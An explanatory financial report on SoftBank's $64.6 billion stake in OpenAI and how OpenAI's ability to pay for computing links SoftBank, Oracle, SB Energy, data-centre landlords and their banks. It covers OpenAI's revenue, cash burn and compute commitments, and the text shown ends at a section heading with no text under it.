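# SoftBank's exposure to OpenAI and the financing chain to Oracle and other AI infrastructure firms

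## The companies, and what each has promised the others

SoftBank Group is a Japanese investment company, and OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 13 percent, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), and much of that money is borrowed. OpenAI spends heavily on computing, which it buys from firms such as Oracle that have themselves borrowed and signed long leases to supply it. One supplier, the data-centre and power developer SB Energy, is a SoftBank company. A bad year at OpenAI would therefore hurt SoftBank and its lenders, Oracle, Oracle's landlords and the banks that financed their buildings, though not all in the same way or at the same time.

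OpenAI is private, so its shares have no daily market price. It has also postponed its planned stock-market listing, according to 凤凰网's *英媒：孙正义AI雄心超出软银承受能力，拿什么控制“三层蛋糕”？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times interview. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015, and in October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside profit.

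Two companies carry the SoftBank name, and confusing them leads to wrong figures. SoftBank Corp. is a mobile-phone carrier in Japan. Its parent, SoftBank Group Corp., is a holding company that owns stakes in other firms, including a majority of the chip designer Arm, and runs the SoftBank Vision Funds. SoftBank Group made the OpenAI investment through Vision Fund 2 and took on the debt for it.

Oracle, long known for database software, now also rents out computing power over the internet. Peck (2026), in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks*, called Oracle the weakest of the "hyperscalers", the few companies that run global computing networks, because it has the lowest credit rating among them. Oracle often does not own the buildings that hold its machines. At Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trains its models on Oracle's cloud, the developer Crusoe told the blog Where's Your Ed At that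 a joint venture of Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure had paid for construction. Vantage Data Centers is the builder in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Banks lend to owners like these based on expected rent.

### From one venture to many contracts

SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in September 2024, and by the following March it had put in $2.2 billion. On January 21, 2025, the two companies announced Stargate, a new company that was to invest $500 billion over four years in computing sites for OpenAI in the United States, $100 billion of it immediately. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility. The equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was to be chairman. Oracle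 was also a technology partner, along with Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Ten weeks later SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion more in OpenAI, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). People often confuse this sum with the money for Stargate, which would have gone into data centers for OpenAI to use rather than a stake in the company.

The joint company never became the main vehicle for building data centres. In July 2025 OpenAI agreed directly with Oracle to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). According to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*, that deal and a smaller one with CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, covered almost as much capacity as the Stargate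 partners had first pledged. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said on an earnings call that the Stargate entity had not yet been formed.

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank divided the development of the five additional sites they announced in September 2025. Oracle was to develop three, in Texas, New Mexico and the Midwest, which together with a possible extension at Abilene could supply over 5.5 gigawatts. SoftBank and OpenAI were to develop the other two, at Lordstown in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas, which could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center* (2025) put the OpenAI–Oracle agreement at more than $300 billion over five years.

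By February 2026 the joint venture had hired no staff and was not actively developing any data centre, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The article cites The Information, which spoke to three people involved who said the partners had argued over responsibilities and structure. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the venture in favour of large bilateral deals. Much of this comes from unnamed people, but it is consistent with OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy". In April 2026, its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* announced that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts and added that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve".

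The companies' actual commitments are in separate contracts, each between two or three parties. SoftBank, Oracle and MGX have not paid into a common fund through which they would share losses, and the $500 billion was a target that nobody is obliged to pay.

### Who loses first

An invented example shows how those contracts differ. A company called Lab sells an AI service. An investor buys a tenth of Lab's shares for $100 million, borrowing $60 million of that from a bank. A landlord builds a data center for $200 million, using $40 million of its own money and a $160 million project loan. The borrower on a project loan is a company that owns only that site and repays the loan from the rent. A computing firm called Cloud leases the data center for fifteen years at $25 million a year, fills it with chips, and sells the computing to Lab for $70 million a year under a five-year contract.

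Suppose first that Lab grows more slowly than hoped but pays all its bills. Its shares lose half their value, so the investor's $100 million stake is now worth $50 million. The stake is equity, a claim only on what remains after everyone else has been paid, so the investor loses first and can lose even if Lab never misses a payment. The bank's loan to the investor is a fixed claim. The bank is still owed $60 million, and it will seek the $10 million that the shares no longer cover from the investor's other assets. The bank loses money only if those assets can't cover the gap.

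SoftBank accounts for its OpenAI stake at fair value, so such a fall would enter its accounts at once. Each quarter it estimates what the shares would sell for and records the change as profit or loss, though no cash has moved. In the nine months to December 2025, OpenAI supplied 2.8 trillion of the 4.2 trillion yen in investment profits that SoftBank reported, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group’s Net Profit Grows Fivefold in April-Dec* (2026).

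If the investor's $60 million is a bridge loan, due within a year or so, the investor is counting on repaying it by issuing bonds, taking out longer loans or selling other assets. A fall in Lab's value just before the due date would make new lenders wary when the investor needs them. SoftBank has used bridge loans, and SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the limit of one as $40 billion.

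Suppose Lab stops paying Cloud after two years. Lab still owes $210 million for the remaining three, and Cloud's claim ranks ahead of Lab's shareholders, but Cloud will collect only what Lab has left. Cloud must still pay its rent, plus, say, $20 million a year for the chips and $10 million a year to run the hall. Cloud made $15 million a year with Lab as a customer. If the best replacement pays $40 million a year, Cloud will lose $15 million a year. The landlord has lost nothing yet, because its tenant is Cloud, which is still paying rent.

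The landlord also loses money if Cloud fails. If the hall then sells for $120 million with the whole $160 million loan outstanding, the landlord loses its $40 million and the bank is short by another $40 million. The bank can claim that shortfall from the landlord's parent company if the loan has recourse, but otherwise has to absorb it.

Real contracts can change this order. OpenAI has taken a 20-year lease on PORTS-Pike, a campus that SB Energy is building in Ohio, and starts paying rent on each block of capacity only when that block is finished. Until then, the builder and its backers bear the cost of delay. Nvidia, whose chips will fill the site, has added a residual value guarantee of up to $105 billion, which does not replace 20 years of OpenAI's rent. *黄仁勋、奥特曼、孙正义“抱团20年”*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, explained that if OpenAI leaves, SB Energy must look for another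 tenant, then consider selling the assets, and Nvidia pays only if the result still falls short of an agreed minimum.

### The chain in words

SoftBank borrows money and invests in OpenAI by buying its shares. OpenAI uses that money, along with money from customers and other investors, to buy computing capacity from Oracle and others. Oracle pays rent to the owners of the sites, who repay their banks.

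Trouble at OpenAI would affect both the companies that fund it and the companies it pays. A fall in the value of its shares would hurt SoftBank and its lenders, possibly long before OpenAI missed a bill. Oracle and the landlords would lose out if OpenAI left bills unpaid or renegotiated them, which could happen much later or not at all.

| Link | What joins the two | Contract? |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and its lenders | Bonds, bridge loans and other loans | Yes, with fixed repayment |
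| SoftBank and OpenAI | Preferred shares | Yes, but OpenAI owes no fixed repayment |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Purchase of computing over several years | Yes |
| OpenAI and SB Energy | Leases in Texas and Ohio | Yes, with Ohio rent starting on completion |
| Oracle and site owners | Long leases | Yes |
| Site owners and banks | Project loans | Yes; recourse varies from loan to loan |
| SoftBank and Oracle | OpenAI's ability to pay | No, only the same customer |
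| Oracle and CoreWeave | OpenAI's ability to pay | No, only the same customer |

SoftBank is both a shareholder in OpenAI and, through SB Energy, its landlord. In January 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI together invested $1 billion in SB Energy, and OpenAI leased 1.2 gigawatts from it in Milam County, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. OpenAI also holds warrants to acquire more SB Energy shares, and SB Energy has promised to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. OpenAI is therefore SB Energy's tenant, shareholder and supplier, and trouble at OpenAI could affect all three relationships.

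SoftBank has raised a $10 billion loan whose terms refer to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares, which ties its lenders to OpenAI more closely than an ordinary loan would. The shares are not pledged (Singh 2026, *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*), but a large enough fall in their value can oblige SoftBank to post more cash or repay early.

A contract to lease a building that does not exist yet also gives lenders less security than it appears to. Oracle's promise to lease a New Mexico site called Project Jupiter helped its developers borrow some $18 billion from about 20 banks in 2025. In September 2026, after the state land commissioner had rejected part of the plans, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which reserves the right to delay payments because of events outside its control. The notice does not cancel the lease, and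 Oracle says the project remains on schedule.

The two "no" rows in the table still carry risk. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating. The difference came largely from how investors had adjusted the figure to compare it with a rival's. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day and Oracle's fell 6 percent. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found no mention of OpenAI in filings made that day or the next by seven suppliers whose shares had dropped. One day's trading does not prove cause, but it does show how the shares of firms with no claim on each other can fall together. Lower share and bond prices make it more expensive for each firm to raise money.

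### Direct dealings between SoftBank and Oracle

On the public evidence, Oracle's creditors have no claim on SoftBank. Nothing in the two firms' joint announcements suggests that SoftBank guarantees any of Oracle's debt. Crusoe denied that SoftBank had any part in funding construction at Abilene, and in New Mexico Oracle's lease helped the developers borrow. In November 2026 Oracle said that its OpenAI contract was fully funded after it raised $20 billion itself, as Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. A guarantee would belong among the contingent liabilities in the notes to SoftBank's accounts, where a lender to Oracle who wanted certainty would check.

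SoftBank and Oracle have done business directly, mostly on a modest scale. Their largest deal was SoftBank's purchase of Ampere, a server-chip designer, for $6.5 billion in cash. According to Verdict, the previous owners were the private-equity firm Carlyle (59.65 percent), Oracle (32.27 percent) and an affiliate of Arm (the rest). SoftBank Group's *Completion of Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025) dates the completion to November 25, 2025. SoftBank paid Oracle once, and the sale ended Oracle's ownership of Ampere.

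SoftBank Corp., the phone company, runs a cloud service in its own Japanese data centres on Oracle Alloy, a package that lets a partner sell Oracle's cloud under its own control. SoftBank Corp. (2025) announced the plan in October 2025, and the service opened in eastern Japan the following April. Its generative AI uses Sarashina, a Japanese language model that a SoftBank subsidiary built, so this business does not depend on OpenAI paying its bills. Fortune (2025) found in regulatory filings that SoftBank Group had also bought about $170 million of Oracle shares by the end of March 2025, a small sum compared with the $64.6 billion.

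SoftBank has a newer connection to data-centre owners through DigitalBridge, a fund manager it finished buying on September 30, 2026. DigitalBridge's funds own large stakes in data-centre operators, including Vantage, which TechInformed identified as the builder of the Port Washington campus, a Stargate site in which Oracle is also a partner. DigitalBridge's chief executive, Marc Ganzi, told the Financial Times that his firm would raise money from outside investors and stay off SoftBank's balance sheet. Telecompaper's *SoftBank completes USD 3.1 bn acquisition of DigitalBridge* (2026) nonetheless describes the firm as a controlled subsidiary under separate management. If a Vantage site failed, the funds' investors would lose money before SoftBank did, except where SoftBank had invested in the fund itself. Ganzi expects SoftBank to invest in future funds.

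Adding up the headline sums would badly overstate the exposure, because the same dollar can be counted as OpenAI's promise, Oracle's contracted revenue, rent due to a site owner and a repayment due to a bank. The measurement has to start with the cash OpenAI can raise and the bills it has agreed to pay. The next step is to establish what SoftBank's stake cost, what it is worth now, the debt behind it, and how a fall in OpenAI's value would affect SoftBank's borrowing limits. SoftBank's own commitments to data centres and power need a separate count. Oracle's dependence on OpenAI follows, and then the debts of the smaller suppliers, landlords and banks further along the chain. The prices of these firms' bonds, shares and default insurance provide an outside check on the results, and a stress test can then combine these links and count each loss once.

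## Checking whether OpenAI can pay for the computing it has ordered

OpenAI probably has enough money to pay its bills through 2027, even if its sales stop growing. The risk is in 2028 to 2030, when most of the payments for the computing it plans to buy fall due. To make those payments, OpenAI needs both sales at about seven times today's rate and roughly $110 billion in new money from investors or lenders.

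OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts. Nearly every figure used to judge whether it can pay for the computing it has ordered comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists or from presentations OpenAI prepared for other companies and investors. The figures agree fairly well with one another, but OpenAI chooses how to calculate several of them.

### Sales since the summer

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, but it lost $21 billion that year, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). OpenAI now expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, of which $10 billion came in the third quarter, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

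Newspapers more often quote annualized revenue, or the run rate, which projects a full year's revenue from a short period, perhaps a month. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI adds the money from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of what customers will pay for usage. When sales are rising, the run rate is higher than actual revenue. Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion works out at $40 billion a year, but the run rate at the end of that quarter was already about $50 billion.

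OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, the Wall Street Journal reported on December 3. That was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the fourth quarter, which implies an outlook of a little over $60 billion and a gap of about $1 billion a month. Consumers and businesses both spent less than the company expected in October and November, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). Landymore reports that revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters.

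The Journal's sources put much of the blame on GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that one early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was impressed by how well OpenAI's product operates a computer. OpenAI told her that advertising was "scaling rapidly", that cybersecurity was a growing business, and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. Even if all of this is true, sales could still have stalled, because the enterprise figure stops at the end of September.

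The cause of the stall matters to everyone further down the chain. If customers are moving to Anthropic or Google, demand for computing remains, and a rival could use a data centre that OpenAI no longer wants. If customers in general are spending less on AI, the data centre has no obvious second tenant. The evidence so far suggests that customers are moving to rivals. Forlini describes Anthropic winning business customers and Google's new Neon model gaining market share, but two months of sales is limited evidence. Losing ground to rivals would hurt SoftBank more than the landlords, who could look for another tenant.

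### Can revenue triple in 2027?

OpenAI forecasts revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's, and has given investors the same figure. To reach that from a run rate of $50 billion, revenue would have to grow about 11 percent every month, bringing the run rate to about $175 billion by December 2027. OpenAI grew 50 percent in the third quarter, or about 14 percent a month, but hardly at all in October and November. The forecast is reasonable if growth returns to near its third-quarter pace, but far too high if the slowdown continues.

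There is a good case for the forecast. Revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025 and will have grown about 2.7-fold in 2026 even with the stall. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), more than 9 million business users were paying for ChatGPT in February, and weekly users of Codex, its coding agent, had more than tripled since the start of the year to 1.6 million. After 2027, revenue would need to grow about 50 percent a year to go from $105 billion to the $350 billion that OpenAI projects for 2030, which is slower than any growth the company has recorded lately. The Financial Times, which has reported most of the bad news, still thinks it too soon to conclude that OpenAI has missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

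OpenAI also says it is badly short of machines for both developing and running large models, according to 金融界's *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足* (2026), a Chinese report from September. If OpenAI is turning work away because it lacks machines, each new data centre would bring in revenue, and its enormous orders would be ordinary expansion. But customers spent less than expected in the two months that followed, which weakens that argument. The shortage may be real but affect research more than sales, since training a model uses a great deal of computing long before anybody pays for the result.

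The main reason for doubt is the size of the increase. OpenAI has to add $70 billion of revenue in one year, twice what it expects to earn in all of 2026, while competing with Anthropic, Google and now Amazon, which released its first open model in early December.

### Cash in and cash out

A company's cash burn is its spending minus the money it receives from customers, before any new funding. OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026, and the 2026 burn is about 80 percent above an earlier forecast, which implies a forecast of around $25 billion. OpenAI had once expected its burn to reach $45 billion a year only in 2028, according to Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in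 2026*.

The longest forecast comes from a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal and seen by the Financial Times. Between 2026 and 2030, the company expected revenue of $840 billion, a cash burn of $278 billion and spending of about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. The table below, in billions of dollars, uses the newer December figures for 2026 and 2027. The 2028–2030 row is the July totals minus those figures, so it is an estimate that OpenAI has not published.

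| Period | Revenue | Cash burn | Total spending (revenue plus burn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| 2027 | 105 | 40 | 145 |
| 2028–2030 | 700 | 193 | 893 |
| All five years | 840 | 278 | 1,118 |

Of the $1,118 billion, $856 billion goes to computing, slightly more than OpenAI expects to earn from all its customers. The other $262 billion, a little over $50 billion a year, has to cover everything else, including staff, marketing and the rest of research. This split is rough because partners finance much of the construction (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), so some of the $856 billion may not come out of OpenAI's own cash in those years.

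The table also shows that much of the bill comes due late. If OpenAI paid for all its computing as it used it, and put all its spending in 2026 and 2027 toward computing, it would still have about $630 billion to pay over the last three years. That is more than $200 billion a year, compared with the roughly $80 billion it will spend on everything this year.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and in September the Financial Times expected that money to run out by 2028. In December, a person familiar with the company's finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI could hold more than it raised in March because it already had money then and has raised some since. But the $130 billion may not all be cash that it can spend immediately. If it is, OpenAI will start 2027 with about $125 billion. The next table assumes the planned $145 billion in spending and no new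 funding, and varies only the revenue.

| Revenue in 2027 | Cash burn | Cash left at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| $105 billion (OpenAI's forecast) | $40 billion | $85 billion |
| $75 billion | $70 billion | $55 billion |
| $50 billion (no growth from November) | $95 billion | $30 billion |

The bottom row is harsher than reality would be, because OpenAI would need fewer machines to serve fewer customers and would surely cut its spending. Even in that row, OpenAI would get through 2027 with $30 billion left. But it would enter 2028 with sales of $50 billion a year and plans to spend four times that on computing. It could not carry out those plans, and its suppliers would find out during 2027.

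If the forecasts hold, OpenAI will have $85 billion at the end of 2027 and then burn $193 billion by the end of 2030, so it will have to raise about $110 billion from outside. It could easily need more. Between May and July, OpenAI cut its forecast of the five-year burn from about $305 billion to $278 billion, but the overrun in 2026 alone is about $20 billion. If that comes on top of the July total, it cancels most of the reduction.

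None of this shows when OpenAI will first make a profit. In the third quarter its operating loss was about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.35 for each dollar of sales. Part of that spending was stock compensation, which uses no cash. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million in its latest quarter, Dina reports. OpenAI could burn $278 billion over the five years to 2030 and might still make a profit in that final year, with revenue of $350 billion, but that would be too late to pay its 2028 bills.

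### How large the order is

Four totals for OpenAI's computing have circulated in 2026, and they are not measurements of the same thing.

| When | Total to 2030 | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| February | About $600 billion | A target for computing that OpenAI gave investors |
| July, in press reports | $750 billion | Projected spending on computing |
| July, in OpenAI's presentation | About $856 billion | Projected spending on computing and infrastructure |
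| December | $750 billion | "Commitments" to computing infrastructure |

Part of the increase is a change of plan. OpenAI had presented the February target as a scaled-back version of its earlier ambitions, but five months later it raised its projection by a quarter. It wanted more computing to give its models an edge while rivals were competing for the same machines, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. The gap between $750 billion and $856 billion may be partly a difference in definition, because the presentation added infrastructure to computing, and Stan warns that the two categories may not match.

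The description of the $750 billion has also changed, from a projection in July to a commitment by December in Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). A company can drop a projection, but a signed order binds it, and the public totals do not separate the two. In November it emerged that Microsoft had declined an optional 700 megawatts at a planned campus in Texas that the computing firm Nscale is developing, though its existing agreement there continues unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). Counting the whole campus as Microsoft's commitment would therefore have overstated what it had agreed to.

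The totals also depend on which end date is used. OpenAI has extended its contract with Amazon's cloud business to eight years, for a total of $138 billion, so a count that stops at 2030 leaves out part of that sum. Anthropic can be used for comparison because it had to publish a schedule of its commitments when it listed its shares. They total $900.9 billion, more than any of OpenAI's totals, but they run to 2045 and only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

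A lender to one of OpenAI's suppliers needs the same schedule for OpenAI, with firm orders separated from options. OpenAI probably included a similar schedule in the draft prospectus it filed confidentially in June. Until the prospectus becomes public, $750 billion or $856 billion is best treated as an upper estimate of what OpenAI intends to spend by 2030. The company would owe a smaller, unknown amount if it stopped ordering tomorrow.

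### Finding the other $110 billion

OpenAI can sell shares privately, sell them on a stock exchange, or borrow. All three are harder than they were in the spring.

In February OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The round closed in March at $122 billion, bringing the valuation to $852 billion. In September OpenAI sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, so it cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and it has since given investors more time. It had raised about $11 billion at a first closing, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their firm's wealthy clients wanted to take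 part, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

The missing $9 billion would cover less than three months of the gap between OpenAI's spending and its income, and the company can do without it for now. The price matters more. A private valuation is what the latest buyers agreed to pay, and if a round of this size struggles at $1.25 trillion, a much bigger sale may need a lower price. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly. That would still be well above the March valuation, but any reduction matters to SoftBank and its lenders.

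Reports that OpenAI's listing would slip to 2027 first appeared in late June, according to 董 in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*, the month OpenAI filed its confidential papers. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, citing concerns about AI safety. The latest target is the first half of 2027. On the cash figures above, a delay of a few more months would not leave OpenAI unable to pay its bills, but a delay of two years could. OpenAI's plan requires it to raise about as much as the largest listing in history, Anthropic's in November, or to borrow the equivalent. That listing raised $81 billion by Landymore's count and more than $100 billion by Dina's.

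A good credit rating, which grades how likely a borrower is to repay, would make it easier for OpenAI to get loans. OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, and that makes borrowing expensive. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that both companies' bankers have been pressing for investment-grade ratings, which are BBB- or better on S&P's scale. Anything lower is "junk". The bankers are aiming for BBB-, the grade Oracle holds, because insurers and banks with cautious investment rules could then buy the companies' bonds, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* (鲍, 2026).

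The bankers' case rests on fast-growing sales and the very high value of the shares. A company worth a trillion dollars can, in principle, repay a loan by selling a few more shares. But AI companies have huge running costs and OpenAI has yet to earn a profit, so bondholders want to know where the interest will come from. The shares' value also gives lenders little protection if investors are already refusing to pay it, because the company would most need to sell shares just when their price had fallen.

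AIR Platforms, a small rating firm that uses AI, gave OpenAI an early rating below investment grade and Anthropic one within it, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026). Fund managers expect even Anthropic to get only BB, two steps below investment grade. An agency seems unlikely to rate OpenAI higher than Anthropic, because OpenAI's quarterly operating loss is more than twenty times as large. OpenAI could still borrow at junk rates, but the interest would increase its cash burn, and the new lenders would rank ahead of SoftBank.

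### Paying less without defaulting

If OpenAI runs short of money, it is more likely to postpone payments, order less, transfer its capacity to another customer, or ask for a lower price than to stop paying altogether. Each choice divides the loss differently, as the invented companies from the earlier example show. Lab pays Cloud $70 million a year for computing. Cloud's costs are $55 million, and any other customer would pay only $40 million for the same capacity.

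| What Lab does | Lab's net cost that year | Cloud's result that year |
|---|---|---|
| Pays as agreed | $70 million | $15 million profit |
| Postpones a year's payment | Nothing, but $70 million later | $55 million short of cash |
| Halves its order, and Cloud re-lets the rest | $35 million | Breaks even |
| Sublets everything at the market price | $30 million | $15 million profit |
| Negotiates the price down to $50 million | $50 million | $5 million loss |
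| Stops paying, and Cloud finds a new customer | Nothing, but Cloud has a claim | $15 million loss |

Subletting is the only option that leaves the supplier unharmed, and it works only while the contract allows it and other customers want the machines. Postponement is the most dangerous option for a supplier with heavy debts. The supplier loses nothing on paper, but its own rent and interest still fall due on time.

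Much larger and safer customers than OpenAI have used several of these methods in the past few months. Oracle sent its force majeure notice over the New Mexico site because of energy delays, according to Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026). ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026) reports that Oracle was also seeking to postpone lease and loan payments. Microsoft pulled out of a deal to lease capacity at a planned Nscale data centre near London, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026) reports that Microsoft is also winding down a 2023 agreement to rent computing from Oracle, which relied on Nvidia equipment that is now out of date,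 though its newer agreements will probably continue. Microsoft could afford all of these contracts, so a supplier can lose business even when its customer isn't short of money.

When OpenAI has scaled back its plans, it has mostly done so before they became contracts. Separate deals replaced the Stargate joint venture, and the February spending target was lower than what had been discussed earlier. A letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI turned into a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). That change reduced the money coming in to OpenAI but not the money it owed. OpenAI did not miss a payment or cut a signed order in any of these cases. It did reopen its Amazon contract, but the revised contract was longer.

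If OpenAI asks for easier terms, its largest suppliers will find it hard to refuse. When S&P downgraded Oracle in July, it named OpenAI as a key credit risk, because OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted future revenue and Oracle would struggle to fill its data centers without it. A supplier that depends so heavily on one customer has good reason to accept a lower price or later payment rather than let that customer fail.

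## What SoftBank's OpenAI stake cost, what it is worth and how it was paid for

SoftBank put $64.6 billion into OpenAI between September 2024 and October 2026, and it values the stake at about $109.6 billion in its own accounts. OpenAI's value would have to fall by about 41 percent before the stake was worth less than SoftBank paid for it. Because SoftBank has already paid, it cannot renegotiate the amount the way Oracle or a landlord can bargain with OpenAI over a bill.

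The debt is the more pressing problem. SoftBank has replaced a loan due in March 2027 with longer-term, more expensive debt. The largest of the new bank loans is due in 2028, when OpenAI's own bills start to rise steeply.

### The purchases

SoftBank's total includes shares it holds indirectly and excludes shares it has sold. The table combines the yearly totals in SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) with the dates of the individual payments.

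| When | Amount ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| April 2025 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| December 26, 2025 | 22.5 | 32.2 |
| Other purchases after March 2025, less sales | 2.4 | 34.6 |
| April 1, 2026 | 10.0 | 44.6 |
| July 1, 2026 | 10.0 | 54.6 |
| October 2026 | 10.0 | 64.6 |

In March 2025, SoftBank committed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI but planned to pass $10 billion of that to co-investors, which left its own share at $30 billion. It paid that share in April and December 2025. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put its stake at about 11 percent after the December payment. The $40 billion bridge loan SoftBank signed in March 2026 is separate from the 2025 commitment.

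SoftBank's three 2026 payments bought shares in the round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. 金融界's *AI豪赌遭反噬！数据中心项目减记及科技股持仓走软拖累下 软银(SFTBY.US)Q2巨亏71亿美元* (2026) confirmed in November that SoftBank had made the last payment.

The round diluted SoftBank's earlier 11 percent stake to about 9.4 percent (11 × 730 ÷ 852), and the new $30 billion bought another 3.5 percent (30 ÷ 852). The total of 12.9 percent is consistent with the 13 percent figure. SoftBank calculates its percentage as if every share in the round had been issued, and it counts staff share awards and convertible securities. It leaves out warrants held by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, so the percentage would drop somewhat if the foundation exercised them.

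### The fund that holds the shares

SoftBank holds the stake through Vision Fund 2, which invests mainly in unlisted technology companies. At the end of June 2026 SoftBank valued its OpenAI holding at $89.6 billion, nearly three-quarters of the fund's $123.8 billion in unsold investments. SoftBank Group's *Investor Briefing* (2026) reports a total gain of $20.5 billion since the fund began, less than half of the $45 billion SoftBank has booked on OpenAI. The fund's other investments have therefore lost more than $20 billion overall. They would do little to offset a sharp fall in OpenAI's value.

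A company controlled by Masayoshi Son has 17.25 percent of the ordinary equity in the part of Vision Fund 2 that covers its unlisted investments, except any that SoftBank's board has excluded. SoftBank has the other 82.75 percent and all of the fund's preferred equity. At the end of June, Son's company had not paid for its share. It owed SoftBank $3.15 billion, including a $400 million premium, and SoftBank carried the company's interest in the fund at the same amount.

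The arrangement raises a governance question, because Son decides how much to invest in OpenAI and may gain personally from it with money he still owes. It hardly affects the size of a potential loss, since the two sums cancel out and $3 billion is small beside $109.6 billion. But if the fund's value collapsed, Son's interest would shrink while his debt stayed the same, and SoftBank would depend on his ability to pay.

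The shares SoftBank bought in 2026 are preferred shares, which usually entitle their owners to be paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. They convert automatically into common shares when OpenAI lists, so a listing would remove that priority. It would also give the stake a daily price and make the shares much easier to sell or borrow against, which is why SoftBank's investors care so much about the date. SoftBank's own shares fell by as much as 13 percent on September 14, the Monday after Sam Altman ruled out a listing this year, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026).

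### How SoftBank values shares that nobody trades

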